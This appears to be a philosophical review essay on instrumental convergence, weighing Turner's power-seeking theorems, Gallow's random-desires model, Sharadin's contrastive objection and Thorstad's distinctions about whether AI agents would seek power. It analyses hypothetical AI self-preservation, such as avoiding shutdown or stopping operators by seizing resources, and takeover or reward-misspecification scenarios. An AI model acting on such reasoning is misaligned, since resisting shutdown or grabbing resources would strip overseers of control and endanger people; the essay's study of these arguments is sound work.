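Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain symmetry conditions, the action that leaves more options open is optimal for at least as many arrangements of any reward function as the alternative. Agents that maximise their long-run average reward therefore tend to avoid shutdown. In a model with the rules of *Pac-Man* but arbitrary rewards, they tend to avoid dying at once. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, raises the lower bound for a toy environment from half of the arrangements to three-quarters.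 In *Pac-Man*, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes dying immediately optimal.

These results are stronger than Bostrom's claim in one way, because an optimal action is at least as good as every alternative, not just better than some baseline. But they concern a rather thin kind of power. By this measure, even a robot that avoids breaking a vase is keeping its options open. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions. This can happen because their measure of power is an average, which a few very large rewards can raise. They only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

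The count also depends on how we divide up the states. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If we replace shutdown in the small example with three Dreamland states, the highest of the five rewards falls in Dreamland three times out of five. Thorstad thinks this creates a dilemma. A sophisticated agent might value all the Dreamland states alike, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. But if the number is a good guide, designers could keep their systems harmless by offering them Dreamland.

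### Gallow's test

J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), also uses a best-means standard, but he starts from random desires. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, about whose intrinsic desires we know nothing. For every way the world could turn out, a number represents how well it would satisfy her. Gallow draws these numbers at random, subject to three conditions:

- We don't expect any one world to satisfy Sia better than any other.
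- Each number is as likely to be a given distance above the average as below it.
- Learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

Sia then chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. Gallow counts an action as a convergent means if her chance of choosing it from a menu of *n* actions is greater than 1 in *n*. This is a weak condition, since an action can meet it and still be unlikely to be chosen.

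If Sia has only two options, her desires are as likely to favour the first over the second as the reverse, whatever those options are. So in a single choice between seizing a power station and leaving it alone, we should give even odds to each.

A bias can appear when there are three or more options. The expected utility of an action is an average of the values of the worlds it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. An average of many random numbers is usually close to the middle, while a single random number is often far from it. An action with a certain outcome is therefore more likely than an uncertain one to be the best on the menu. (It is also more likely to be the worst.)

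Suppose the numbers follow a normal distribution, and Sia must choose between one action with a certain outcome and two actions that each have four equally likely outcomes. If no two actions share an outcome, she has about a 40 per cent chance of choosing the certain action and a 30 per cent chance of choosing each of the others. However uncertain the other two are, her chance of choosing the certain action never exceeds 50 per cent. This agrees with Gallow's proof that each of three actions always has at least a 25 per cent chance of being chosen.

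So Sia is biased towards actions that leave less to chance. Gallow doubts that this favours the items on Bostrom's list. If Sia improved her own intelligence, she couldn't be sure what she would choose afterwards, which seems to leave more to chance. Keeping herself alive might also leave more to chance if she is a new and disruptive kind of agent.

The second bias is towards preserving her desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between two prizes, A and B. If she lets someone change her desires now, she will certainly choose A. If she keeps them, she will choose whichever she prefers. Gallow allows that she may also care about whether her desires change, so she compares one world, in which she changes and gets A, with the better of two worlds in which she doesn't change. If all three are equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her desires two times out of three.

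The third bias, towards having more choices later, works in a similar way. Suppose a different prize is available on each of five days, and Sia can take only one. One of her five plans is to take the first prize, and the other four begin with waiting. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, there is an 80 per cent chance that she will wait on the first day.

This comes close to supporting Bostrom's claims about survival and resources, but Gallow argues that having more choices is different from surviving or having resources. He imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one of her many possible plans begins with the safe option, so if she settles on a plan at the start, she is much more likely to play roulette, other things being equal.

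Bostrom's list contains survival, goal preservation, better cognition, better technology and resources. Gallow finds support only for goal preservation. Some ends clearly count against the other items. If Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, developing new technology or hoarding resources would delay the delivery. He concludes that the biases he found give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating superintelligence.

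### Objections to the test

Gallow first presented these results in a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), and readers objected to several steps. One argued that his examples left out the actions that matter, those that put an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later, such as improving technology. This reader expected that if Sia could act a million times, most random desires would favour gaining technology and resources early and using them afterwards.

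Gallow replied that, for any two complete plans, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second, but that two biases affect the choice of an early step. One favours a step that opens up more choices, because more plans begin with it. The other counts against that step, because those plans are less predictable. He didn't know which bias would be stronger in the reader's example.

The reader answered that the result about pairs of plans addresses the wrong question. Suppose one plan makes a million small changes to the world, and another first improves technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Neither plan is more likely to beat the other, but nearly all of the best plans could still begin by improving technology, which is what people mean by instrumental convergence. The reader added that larger changes would still have an advantage if we removed both biases by making everything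 predictable and keeping the number of actions the same.

Whether this is right seems to depend on Gallow's third condition, which other readers attacked because they thought similar worlds would usually be similarly attractive. Suppose Sia cares only about the final temperature of a room. She has ten days and can change the temperature by one degree a day, or she can spend the first day building a machine that changes it by five degrees a day. On any day, she can also leave the temperature alone. With the machine, she can reach a much wider range of temperatures, but only 19 different ones instead of 21. If liking 25 degrees tells us nothing about liking 26, she has little reason to build the machine.

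If she always prefers a hotter room, or always a colder one, building the machine is clearly the best plan. But if the room is at 19 degrees and she wants it at 22, she doesn't need the machine. Dropping Gallow's condition could therefore restore much of instrumental convergence, though mainly for agents who want to push things to an extreme.

Readers also asked whether the biases Gallow identified would lead to Bostrom's conclusions, since a world without other agents might be more predictable, and an agent that wants more choices might need to survive and gather resources. Gallow answered that a plan to eliminate humanity would depend on how people reacted, which is hard to predict, and that a world without people might present Sia with fewer choices. He added that a bias towards one of *n* options only raises its probability above 1 in *n*, so the option may still be very unlikely.

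Another critic thought that selecting a goal at random was arbitrary, and that the only distribution of goals worth considering was the one that training produces. This objection applies equally to Turner and colleagues, who count every arrangement of rewards once. Gallow himself had said that critics should direct their objections at his way of spreading probabilities over desires, which was the most natural one he could think of, and he asked for a better one. His choice was fair to Bostrom, since someone who thinks we can infer nothing about desires from intelligence needs some way of spreading probabilities over them. But we can learn little from it about systems that people have trained for a purpose.

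### What a defender of the argument could claim

The table shows the standard that best fits each argument's wording, and any other standard that the wording allows.

| Argument | Best fit | Other possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Raises the probability of the goal, with no stated baseline | Any helpful means |
| Omohundro's chess robot | Any helpful means | Best means, for a rational economic agent |
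| Carlsmith, as Thorstad presents him | Any helpful means | Best means, for some systems |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Best means | None |
| Turner and colleagues | Best means | None |
| Gallow | Best means | None |

None of these arguments relies entirely on necessary means, which are the most secure basis but a narrow one. A chess robot may need a computer, but it doesn't need a thousand. Even survival is not always necessary. Bostrom notes that software able to copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, because another could continue the work.

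The same problem affects goal preservation. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent can abandon its goal without failing to take a required means to any goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This is a good objection to the view that coherence requires keeping one's goals. It is less effective against Bostrom, who claims only that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it keeps them.

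A defender could instead say that reasons pass to any helpful means, or to whatever gives the goal a better chance than the worst option would. Almost any goal would then give an agent some reason to seek power, and the claim that power is a convergent means would be true. But the museum also gave the agent a slightly stronger reason to work with what it had, and on these principles the president's headache gave him a reason to launch a missile. If an agent has some reason to do nearly everything it could do, we learn very little about whether it should seek power from the fact that it has some reason to.

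The best-means standard avoids this weakness. If seeking power is the best option for an agent's goals, a perfectly rational agent with those goals will seek it, and we don't have to settle how reasons pass from ends to means. But we have to know something about the goals to apply the standard, as Tarsney found when he tried to rank options by power. In the earlier example, seeking power was the best option only for the demanding goal.

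Bostrom combines the two standards in his statement of the thesis. In the first half, he claims only that certain things would raise the chance of achieving many goals, which is compatible with most theories of means. In the second half, he predicts what agents will pursue, which requires something closer to the best-means standard. A defender would do better to use that standard throughout and argue that the AI systems people are likely to build will have demanding goals, and that seeking great power would be the best way to achieve them. That argument would need evidence about how people train AI systems and what they use them for.

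## The objection that reasons for power depend on the alternatives

Bostrom thinks that having more resources would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed, but he doesn't say more likely than what. Sharadin (2024) argues that if the alternative to extreme resources is no resources, the claim is plausible but gives us nothing to fear. If the alternative is a moderate amount, the claim would be frightening but is false. He concludes that nobody needs to be scared because of instrumental convergence, although he agrees that agents with certain goals could be very dangerous.

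### Bostrom's argument in three steps

Sharadin starts from a passage in which Bostrom imagines a superintelligent system whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Bostrom thinks that in many situations this system would have an instrumental reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if possible, to eliminate threats to itself. He adds in a footnote that human beings might be threats and are certainly physical resources. Sharadin reconstructs the argument like this:

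1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of physical resources if and only if doing so promotes one of its goals.
2. Almost whatever a superintelligent agent's goals are, acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes them.
3. So almost whatever its goals are, a superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

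The argument is valid, and Sharadin accepts the first premise, as nearly everyone who writes about instrumental reasons does. He also accepts that agents with very different goals could share a reason. If there were a magic button that immediately achieved one of the goals of whoever pressed it, every agent with a goal would have a reason to press it. He disputes the second premise, so the question is whether extreme resources are like the button.

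Energy is useful for most projects, and an agent with more than it needs can sell the surplus and buy something else, so another unit always seems to help. Sharadin sees the appeal of this reasoning but thinks too much depends on the argument's conclusion for us to rely on intuition. If the conclusion is true, perhaps nobody should build such systems, or only governments should. He therefore asks what it takes to promote a goal, and tests the second premise against the two main kinds of account, which explain promotion in terms of probability or fit.

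He suspects that the reason would usually be extremely weak, but he argues here only about whether it exists.

### Brett the cannibal

Because of the trouble with baselines, Sharadin thinks that anyone who explains promotion in terms of probability should adopt the contrastive account, on which doing one thing rather than another promotes a goal if the first makes the goal more likely than the second would. On this account, the second premise is incomplete until we add an alternative. To show why this matters, he gives a parallel argument about a man called Brett.

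Unless Brett wants to die, he is more likely to get almost anything he wants if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. If we leave the poison out of the conclusion, we wrongly infer that Brett has a reason to cook and eat people almost whatever he wants. The argument supports only a reason to eat people rather than poison, which should worry us only if Brett is likely to face a choice between the two.

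The example shows that we can't drop the comparison when moving from the premise to the conclusion, but not that the argument about resources is equally bad. We know that Brett can eat pasta, and that pasta would serve almost any goal at least as well as people would, so we aren't afraid of him. Sharadin still has to show that there is a similar alternative in the case of resources, one that is harmless and serves most goals just as well.

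### No resources or moderate resources

Sharadin first takes the alternative to be acquiring no resources. He accepts that acquiring extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal. But the resulting reason would lead an agent to do something dangerous only if it had no other options, and he expects superintelligent agents to face that choice rarely, if ever. People could even prevent it by guaranteeing every agent, human or artificial, a basic income that provides moderate resources. His point is that Bostrom's argument should apply in a wide range of situations and so shouldn't be this easy to escape. He isn't proposing the income as a safety policy.

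Sharadin then considers moderate resources as the alternative. A reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous in many situations, assuming that people are safe only if agents with such a reason stop at moderate levels. But many goals don't provide this reason. Sharadin wants to buy a stick of gum right now at the corner shop, and he is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. Someone who wants to be middle class would be worse off with a million. He calls goals like buying gum easy and goals like being middle class humble.

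Two examples can't refute a claim about almost all goals, as Sharadin recognises. He says that there are many goals like these, and suggests in a note that there may be infinitely many. But there could be infinitely many of both kinds, since for every goal of buying one stick of gum on a particular day, there is another of owning as much gum as possible that day. To say which kind is more common, we have to decide how to weight them, as Gallow did when he drew desires at random. Sharadin can fairly answer that it is up to Bostrom to choose the weighting, since Bostrom wants to draw a conclusion without knowing the agent's goals.

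Another limit of the middle-class example is that its goal rules out being rich but not every kind of power. Someone who wanted above all to be certain of a middling income might want to control the tax office. Sharadin says that his argument also applies to extreme power and influence, but the humble goal would then have to change, perhaps to being an ordinary citizen with no special influence over anyone.

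### Other alternatives

Sharadin claims more generally that whenever an alternative makes the second premise true, the conclusion isn't dangerous, and that whenever the conclusion is dangerous, the premise is very unlikely to be true. He supports this with only two alternatives, no power and moderate power, but there are others that matter for AI.

One such case is being switched off. A system that its operators have shut down has no resources, and a guaranteed income would be no use to it. If the operators were about to shut it down and it could stop them only by taking control of a great deal, it would have to choose between extreme resources and none. Most systems would have milder options, such as persuading the operators to wait. But the choice is less far-fetched than the one between people and poison, because operators do switch systems off.

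Another alternative is leaving the resources to a rival. Suppose an agent wants to keep a small museum open, and a rival that wants to demolish it is about to acquire extreme resources. The agent could then have a strong reason to get them first, even though it would need very little to achieve its goal if it were alone. Almost any goal that someone else could thwart might give an agent such a reason, and the situation could be common if there were several powerful agents with conflicting goals.

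These cases show that the dilemma isn't exhaustive, but they don't make the original argument succeed. Each depends on a particular situation, and Bostrom himself thinks that competition makes the argument harder to apply. Agents facing others of similar power may lose more than they gain by expanding, and an agent that starts late may find that others have already taken everything within reach.

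### The argument from fit

Sharadin also tests the second premise against the fit account of promotion. In the simple version he uses, an action promotes a goal if the world in which the agent does it fits the goal better than the actual world did beforehand.

He argues that acquiring resources usually doesn't promote a goal in this sense. If you have a million dollars and acquire one more, the world doesn't match your goal of buying gum any better, because the goal isn't about how many dollars you have. The same is true of most goals and most resources. Extreme resources would improve the fit only if the goal involved having them, and Bostrom can't assume that it does, because his argument is supposed to work for any goal.

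Whether this is right depends on what "the world in which the agent does it" includes. If it includes only how things stand immediately after the action, then acquiring a million dollars doesn't improve the fit, but neither does taking a dollar out of a drawer to buy the gum. Hardly any preparation would promote a goal, so the account would be a poor theory of means, whatever it implies about AI.

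Now suppose it includes everything that happens later. Imagine an agent that wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, and would count 50 per cent with its present equipment and 99 per cent if it first acquired ten thousand counting machines. The world in which it acquires the machines fits its goal better, although the goal isn't about machines. Sharadin anticipates part of this objection. He agrees that resources could make a complete count more likely, but replies that this takes us back to probability and the problem of finding a baseline. In this example, though, the agent never completes the count with or without the machines, so the probability of success is zero either way and the machines promote the goal only by improving the fit.

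The argument from fit therefore adds little to the argument from probability. On the only reading that makes sense of ordinary preparation, we still have to ask how much better extreme resources would serve the goal than moderate ones.

### Open-ended goals

Calculating the decimals of pi, unlike buying gum, is an open-ended goal. An agent with that goal could always use more resources, for example to build larger data centres to store the digits or develop more efficient hardware. Sharadin gives two replies.

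Sharadin's more conciliatory reply accepts, for the sake of argument, that extreme resources promote open-ended goals, and so that an agent with such a goal would be frightening. But Bostrom's conclusion is about superintelligent agents in general, so he would have to show that a large share of them would have open-ended goals, and Sharadin sees no reason to think that most possible goals are open-ended. This is a good reply to an argument that starts from ignorance of the agent's goals. It is less reassuring about systems that people build, because someone might deliberately give one an open-ended goal.

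In the other reply, Sharadin denies that open-ended goals generally favour pursuing extreme resources, even if they favour having them. He would happily own many millions of dollars, but he would rather not pursue them. Pursuing extreme resources is usually harder than pursuing moderate ones, and it can fail in more damaging ways. This reply applies to Bostrom's definition, because he says that the "attainment" of certain things would raise the chances of success and infers from this that agents are likely to pursue them.

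Bostrom does consider the resources an agent would have to use to acquire more. His main example is a superintelligence with mature technology and no serious rivals. If it could build one space probe that made copies of itself, it could gradually colonise much of the observable universe using little more of its existing resources than the first probe required (assuming that nobody else lives there). Even small benefits could then justify the expansion. He also argues that impatience wouldn't stop it. An agent that cares less about resources the later they arrive also cares less about the resources needed to launch another probe in the distant future, so the benefits and the resources used to get them matter less to it together.

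Bostrom accepts that agents without such technology may not find it worthwhile to invest in getting more. So he and Sharadin disagree less about the principle than about which situations matter. Sharadin's reply seems right for an agent that people could still stop. It is much weaker for an agent without rivals, but that agent already has enormous power over people, and its reason to launch probes doesn't explain why it would have sought that power.

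### Do we have to go contrastive?

Sharadin rejects three baselines and concludes that probabilists should be contrastivists. But the worst-option baseline that Bedke and Elson use avoids all of his counterexamples, so probabilists don't have to adopt contrastive reasons.

With the worst option as the baseline, the second premise is true of nearly any goal. Seeking extreme resources promotes a goal as long as the agent could do something worse for that goal, and most agents could destroy themselves. The exceptions are goals for which seeking extreme resources is the worst option, such as never becoming rich. Sharadin suggests in a note that Elson's view also undermines Bostrom's case, but only because he misreads it as requiring an action to outrank every alternative. On Elson's actual view, Bostrom's argument succeeds, and almost every superintelligent agent has a reason to seek extreme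 resources.

This helps Bostrom less than it might seem. On the same baseline, Brett has a reason to cook and eat people, not just a reason to do so rather than eat poison, provided that he could eat poison instead. If someone throws the poison away and no other option is worse than eating people, the reason may disappear. But we have no more cause to fear him than before, because he has at least as strong a reason to eat pasta.

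The same is true of gum. If the chance of success is the same with extreme resources as with moderate ones, Bedke's formula gives the agent equally strong reasons to acquire each. As with Nora's boiler, the baseline doesn't affect the gap between two options. If the reason for an end E has strength g, the gap here is

g × [p(E|extreme) − p(E|moderate)].

So whichever baseline we choose, the agent has more reason to acquire extreme resources than moderate ones only if the extreme ones make achieving the goal more likely. Sharadin's objection concerns this comparison, so it still applies even if reasons aren't contrastive. Bedke also regards his own approach as compatible with contrastivism.

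The objection therefore depends very little on the theory of transmission. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent has any reason to take a means that is no better than the alternatives, but none of the principles favours extreme resources over moderate ones when both serve the goal equally well. The objection depends instead on how many goals extreme resources would serve better, and by how much, which we can't learn from a theory of reasons. Contrastivism mainly makes this question harder to overlook, because anyone who states a reason has to name the alternative.

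### A slightly better chance

Sharadin assumes that someone buying gum is exactly as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. The best reply is that this is almost never true. With a million dollars, you could pay three people to go to three different shops in case one has sold out. That might raise your chance of getting gum from 0.990 to 0.991.

This is a serious problem for the contrastive version of his argument. As Sharadin states the account, doing one thing rather than another promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely, and there is no minimum increase. An increase from 0.990 to 0.991 counts as promotion, just as one from 0.2 to 0.6 does. If extreme resources always add a little certainty, acquiring them rather than moderate resources promotes most goals after all, including easy ones. The best-means standard has the same difficulty, because an option that is better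 by 0.001 is still the best. We see how small the difference is only when we measure the strength of the reasons. If the goal gives a reason of strength 10, the reasons for acquiring extreme and moderate resources would have strengths of 9.91 and 9.90.

Sharadin could say that an action promotes a goal only if it makes a noticeable difference. But buying one of the 500 tickets in the bicycle raffle raises Rhys's chance of winning by just 0.002, and buying a national lottery ticket adds far less. Both still seem to promote winning. It would be hard to find a threshold that included them and excluded the extra certainty about the gum.

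Bostrom made a similar point in 2012, in a footnote that Sharadin cites. He imagines an agent that maximises expected utility and wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check, repeatedly, that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. If there is a 0.99 chance that the batch is right, and each round of checks finds and corrects nine-tenths of the remaining faults, the chance rises to 0.999, then 0.9999, but never reaches 1. Bostrom says that the agent would keep checking, and keep acquiring resources for the checks, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

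Bostrom also considers an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still use resources from elsewhere to run computers that work out better ways of using the planet, or to build stronger defences around it. Bostrom therefore has an answer about easy goals, although Sharadin says he largely ignores both easy and humble ones. The answer doesn't work for humble goals, because checking can't help an agent stay middle class if it has to become extremely rich to pay for the checks.

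Even for easy goals, the answer has limits. Sharadin wants his gum right now, and nobody can get rich in time to make that more certain. Bostrom also assumes that acquiring the resources has no relevant cost to the agent, and trying to get them may put the goal itself at risk. Suppose that the museum has a 0.990 chance of staying open if the agent acquires moderate resources, and a 0.991 chance if it succeeds in acquiring extreme ones. If it tries to acquire extreme resources and fails, the authorities will become suspicious and the museum's chance will fall to 0.5. If the probability of failure is q, trying is better only when

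0.991(1 − q) + 0.5q > 0.990,

so q must be below about 0.002, or one in 500. Sharadin's point about pursuing resources is therefore even stronger for easy goals than for open-ended ones, because the agent has so little to gain.

The paperclips are different, because the agent can finish them before it does anything risky. If it makes the 32 paperclips, runs all the easy checks, and then tries and fails to get resources for more elaborate ones, it has still made the paperclips. Trying is therefore at least as good for its goal as stopping. Bostrom's reply is most convincing for agents like this, which care only about a goal that stays achieved once they achieve it.

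That is a narrow class of agents. If this agent cared even slightly about something that its attempt would damage, it would have a reason to stop as soon as the damage outweighed the value of another check. So the reply may show that extreme resources make most easy goals slightly more likely to be achieved, but not that agents with those goals have most reason to seek such resources. Whether such small gains would move an agent is a separate question.

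### Responses since 2024

No one seems to have published a detailed reply to Sharadin, but later work bears on his objection. Tarsney lists him in a note as a sceptic about instrumental convergence and sets out to "partially vindicate" the claim about power. Tarsney's theory always compares two positions, so the alternative is explicit.

His argument also doesn't require extreme resources to be better for almost every goal. An agent that only wants gum may be indifferent to added options, but agents with more demanding goals will prefer to have them. This makes an agent with unknown goals more likely to choose them, even if a great many goals are easy to achieve. This answers the gum example well, but it doesn't cover the costs and risks of pursuing extreme resources.

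*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion. It applies the argument from added options to whole policies, and points out that a trained system may use its new options badly. It concludes only that resources can be valuable for some objectives in some environments, a claim Sharadin could accept.

The objection has also come up in the debate about whether AI systems would resist being switched off, where the alternative to survival is clear. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists Sharadin among the critics of instrumental convergence. It argues that we can't infer a catastrophic problem with shutdown from the usefulness of self-preservation without substantial further assumptions, including one about how agents balance conflicting goals.

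Thorstad makes a related point without relying on any theory of promotion. Even if many agents pursue power, he argues, it doesn't follow that they will pursue very much of it. Hardly anyone seeks control over all of humanity, for example, partly because most people don't find the prospect appealing. He thinks the argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

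## From having a reason for power to seeking it

Most people could use a billion dollars, but hardly anyone tries to make that much. Gallow, for example, says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it, and he might well fail. So something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing, and an argument that power would help an AI system doesn't show that the system would seek it.

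### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Bostrom's thesis, as Gallow reads it, claims both that power, technology and resources would probably be valuable for a superintelligent agent to have and that it would probably be rational for the agent to pursue them. Bostrom infers the second claim from the first, which Gallow thinks is a mistake. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what the agent would have to give up, how likely the pursuit is to succeed, what happens if it fails, and what else the agent could do instead. An argument for catastrophe needs the second claim, because we can infer how an agent would behave only from that one.

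If "power" just means having more options, even the claim about value has exceptions. Choosing takes longer when there are more options, and other people may resent someone who has more options than they do.

Talk of incentives tends to hide the gap between having a reason for power and seeking it. People often argue that a superintelligent system "will be incentivised" to acquire resources and conclude that it will probably try to. Gallow points out that "incentivised" could mean that the resources would be valuable to the system if it got them, or that it would be rational for the system to try to get them. The first reading is easier to defend, but the conclusion depends on the second.

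Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources so easily that the gap between having a reason for power and seeking it would close. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that the drawbacks of acquiring resources are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis isn't entitled to that assumption.

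This seems only partly right. The woman who wants a hospital for her town should stand for mayor only if her chance of winning is above 0.25. Great skill at campaigning might raise that chance from 0.1 to 0.9, so ability can remove one obstacle whatever she wants. But if she hates public office, or thinks it wrong to win by the methods that would work, her skill doesn't weaken those objections.

An agent's abilities therefore matter most in determining its risk of failure. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world very easily and by many different routes. Without that assumption, an AI system deciding whether to seek power faces much more complicated trade-offs.

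### Thorstad's three claims

Thorstad also divides Bostrom's thesis, and adds a claim about how much power agents would pursue:

- Goal Realization: there are several things that would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: there are several things that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: there are several things that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

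A transmission principle can take us from Goal Realization to the conclusion that many agents have a reason to seek power. It can't take us to Goal Pursuit, because Goal Realization is about goals taken one at a time, and agents usually have several. For example, Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even though the money would be useful. He admits that he sometimes bends his scruples, but he isn't willing to abandon them, even for a great gain.

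*Revisiting the shutdown problem* makes the same point about survival, which may serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set.

A defender of Bostrom could say that Thorstad is a decent person and that an AI system might not be. That is true, but it changes the argument, because Bostrom's thesis was supposed to let us predict behaviour without knowing an agent's final goals. If the prediction holds only for agents that care very little about people, we have to know something about their goals, and most of the danger comes from that lack of concern.

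Goal Pursuit is also much weaker than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Thorstad hopes that his employer will keep paying him every month, which is a way of pursuing money that endangers nobody. In the example with four options, an agent with all three goals had most reason to seek moderate resources. If most agents were like that one, Goal Pursuit would be true of resources, but it would not support predictions of catastrophe.

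### When a weak reason is enough

In a companion paper, *How Strong Are The Instrumental Reasons to Destroy Humanity?* (2024), Sharadin argues that any dangerous convergent reasons are likely to be very weak, potentially as weak as reasons can be. Nobody would need to worry about an ordinary person who had such a reason, but whether we should worry about an AI system that had one depends on how it makes decisions and what other reasons it has.

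In the earlier museum example, the museum has a 0.990 chance of staying open if the agent has moderate resources and a 0.991 chance if it has extreme ones. Suppose the agent can get either for certain. If its reason to keep the museum open has strength 10, its reason to acquire extreme resources is only 0.01 stronger than its reason to acquire moderate ones (9.91 against 9.90).

Suppose two agents have this goal. One also cares very slightly about the shopkeepers whose property it would have to take, which gives it a reason of strength 0.02 against acquiring extreme resources. That lowers the total for extreme resources to 9.89, so it settles for moderate resources. The other cares only about the museum and always does whatever is best for its goal, so it takes the shops. The museum gives both agents the same weak reason to prefer extreme resources to moderate ones, but only the second acts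 on it.

In general, an agent that adds up its reasons will choose extreme resources over moderate ones if

g × (gain in probability) > c,

where g is the strength of its reason for the goal and c is the strength of its reasons against acquiring the extreme resources. The demanding goal from the earlier example, such as eradicating a disease, had a 0.60 chance of success if the agent sought extreme resources and a 0.20 chance if it sought moderate ones. With g at 10 for both goals, the agent makes these choices:

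| Strength of the reasons against | Museum (difference of 0.01) | Demanding goal (difference of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | extreme | extreme |
| 0.02 | moderate | extreme |
| 5 | moderate | moderate |

A scruple 400 times weaker is enough to restrain the agent with the museum. But when nothing opposes the gain, its size makes no difference, because a strict maximiser chooses the best option, however small its advantage. Sharadin's conclusion is therefore reassuring about agents with many concerns, but not about an agent with just one.

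Even an agent that cares only about the museum would seek power only in some circumstances. If it could persuade the town to fund the museum permanently, and this gave the museum a 0.995 chance, it would do that and leave the shops alone. If a failed attempt to gain power would endanger the museum, the agent would try only if failure was very unlikely. So the condition "if nothing opposes it" has to cover risks to the goal itself as well as conflicts with other goals.

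The agent also has to notice the difference. Suppose its estimate of each option's chance of success contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the true chances differ by only 0.001, it would prefer extreme resources to moderate ones about 53 per cent of the time. A difference that small hardly affects its choice, but an agent about as likely to seize a town's shops as to leave them alone isn't safe either. With the demanding goal, the same errors would almost never change its choice.

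Instead of maximising, an agent could accept any option that gives the museum at least a 0.95 chance. Moderate and extreme resources both meet that threshold, so the rule allows the agent to choose extreme resources but doesn't favour them.

### Is there a single goal?

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that instrumental convergence scenarios tend to treat an intelligent agent as a unitary optimiser with one overriding goal that determines all its instrumental goals. Biological intelligence works differently. When people are hungry they eat without restraint, and when they are less hungry they remember that they want to lose weight.

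This is a fair description of people, but it offers limited reassurance. The wish to lose weight persists, but it often fails to restrain people when they are tempted. If an agent's concerns vary in strength with its situation, we would need to know that its concern for people is strong when it has a chance to seize power, not just on average.

Thorstad mentions a related doubt but doesn't pursue it. Many arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit rely on the assumption that AI systems have goals and optimise them, often as expected-utility maximisers, and this may not be obvious. Gallow asks a more basic question, which is why an intelligent system must have desires at all. Perhaps it could play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without any desire to do so, just as most machines work without desires. He sets the question aside to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms.

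### How the opposing reasons could be missing

Thorstad considers an argument meant to supply the missing step. Its premises are that people will soon deploy many misaligned AI systems, and that such systems would pursue some things far enough to disempower humanity.

His main objection is that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would be afraid of it. For the argument to work, the misalignment must be much more serious, and he suggests two kinds. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent assigns far too little disvalue to some ways of disempowering humanity. In rapid swamping, an agent values some other goal so much that a feasible amount of success at it would outweigh the disvalue of disempowering humanity.

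In the inequality above, underweighting makes c too small, and swamping makes the left-hand side too large. Suppose an agent has a reason of strength 1,000,000 not to disempower humanity, and values every extra billion digits of pi at 1. If taking over the world's computers would let it calculate two million billion more digits, their value would outweigh that reason by two to one, even though the agent cares a great deal about humanity. A goal like keeping a museum open can't swamp other reasons this way, because it can contribute at most 10. Swamping requires a goal whose value keeps growing as the agent gains more resources.

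Thorstad discusses three reasons to expect either kind. First, designers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Second, a goal that works well in training may work badly elsewhere. An agent that learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys too, and where there were plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Third, misaligned goals may be hard to detect, especially if a system has an incentive to hide them.

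Thorstad accepts that all of this happens to some degree. He replies that no known example involves nearly as much misalignment as the argument needs, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems. He illustrates this with a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every human tumours to run trials. When Thorstad put the idea to the language model GPT-4o, it refused, on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives and not to cause needless harm.

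The example shows that a language model can understand an instruction better than a crude reward function can express it. But Thorstad's earlier *What power-seeking theorems do not show* separates moral understanding from moral motivation. Thorstad says there that we can't assume a superintelligent agent would fail to understand why disempowering humanity is wrong, and that anyone who thinks the agent wouldn't care has to argue for this. A model's answer in a conversation is good evidence of what it understands, but much weaker evidence of what it would do as an agent with tools, a long task and an easy shortcut.

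He also accuses many arguments about AI and power of treating agents as wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to represent or respond to the reasons against doing so. This criticism seems fair for models that describe an agent only by a simple reward function. It is less fair to Bostrom, who can say that an agent might fully understand those reasons and be indifferent to them.

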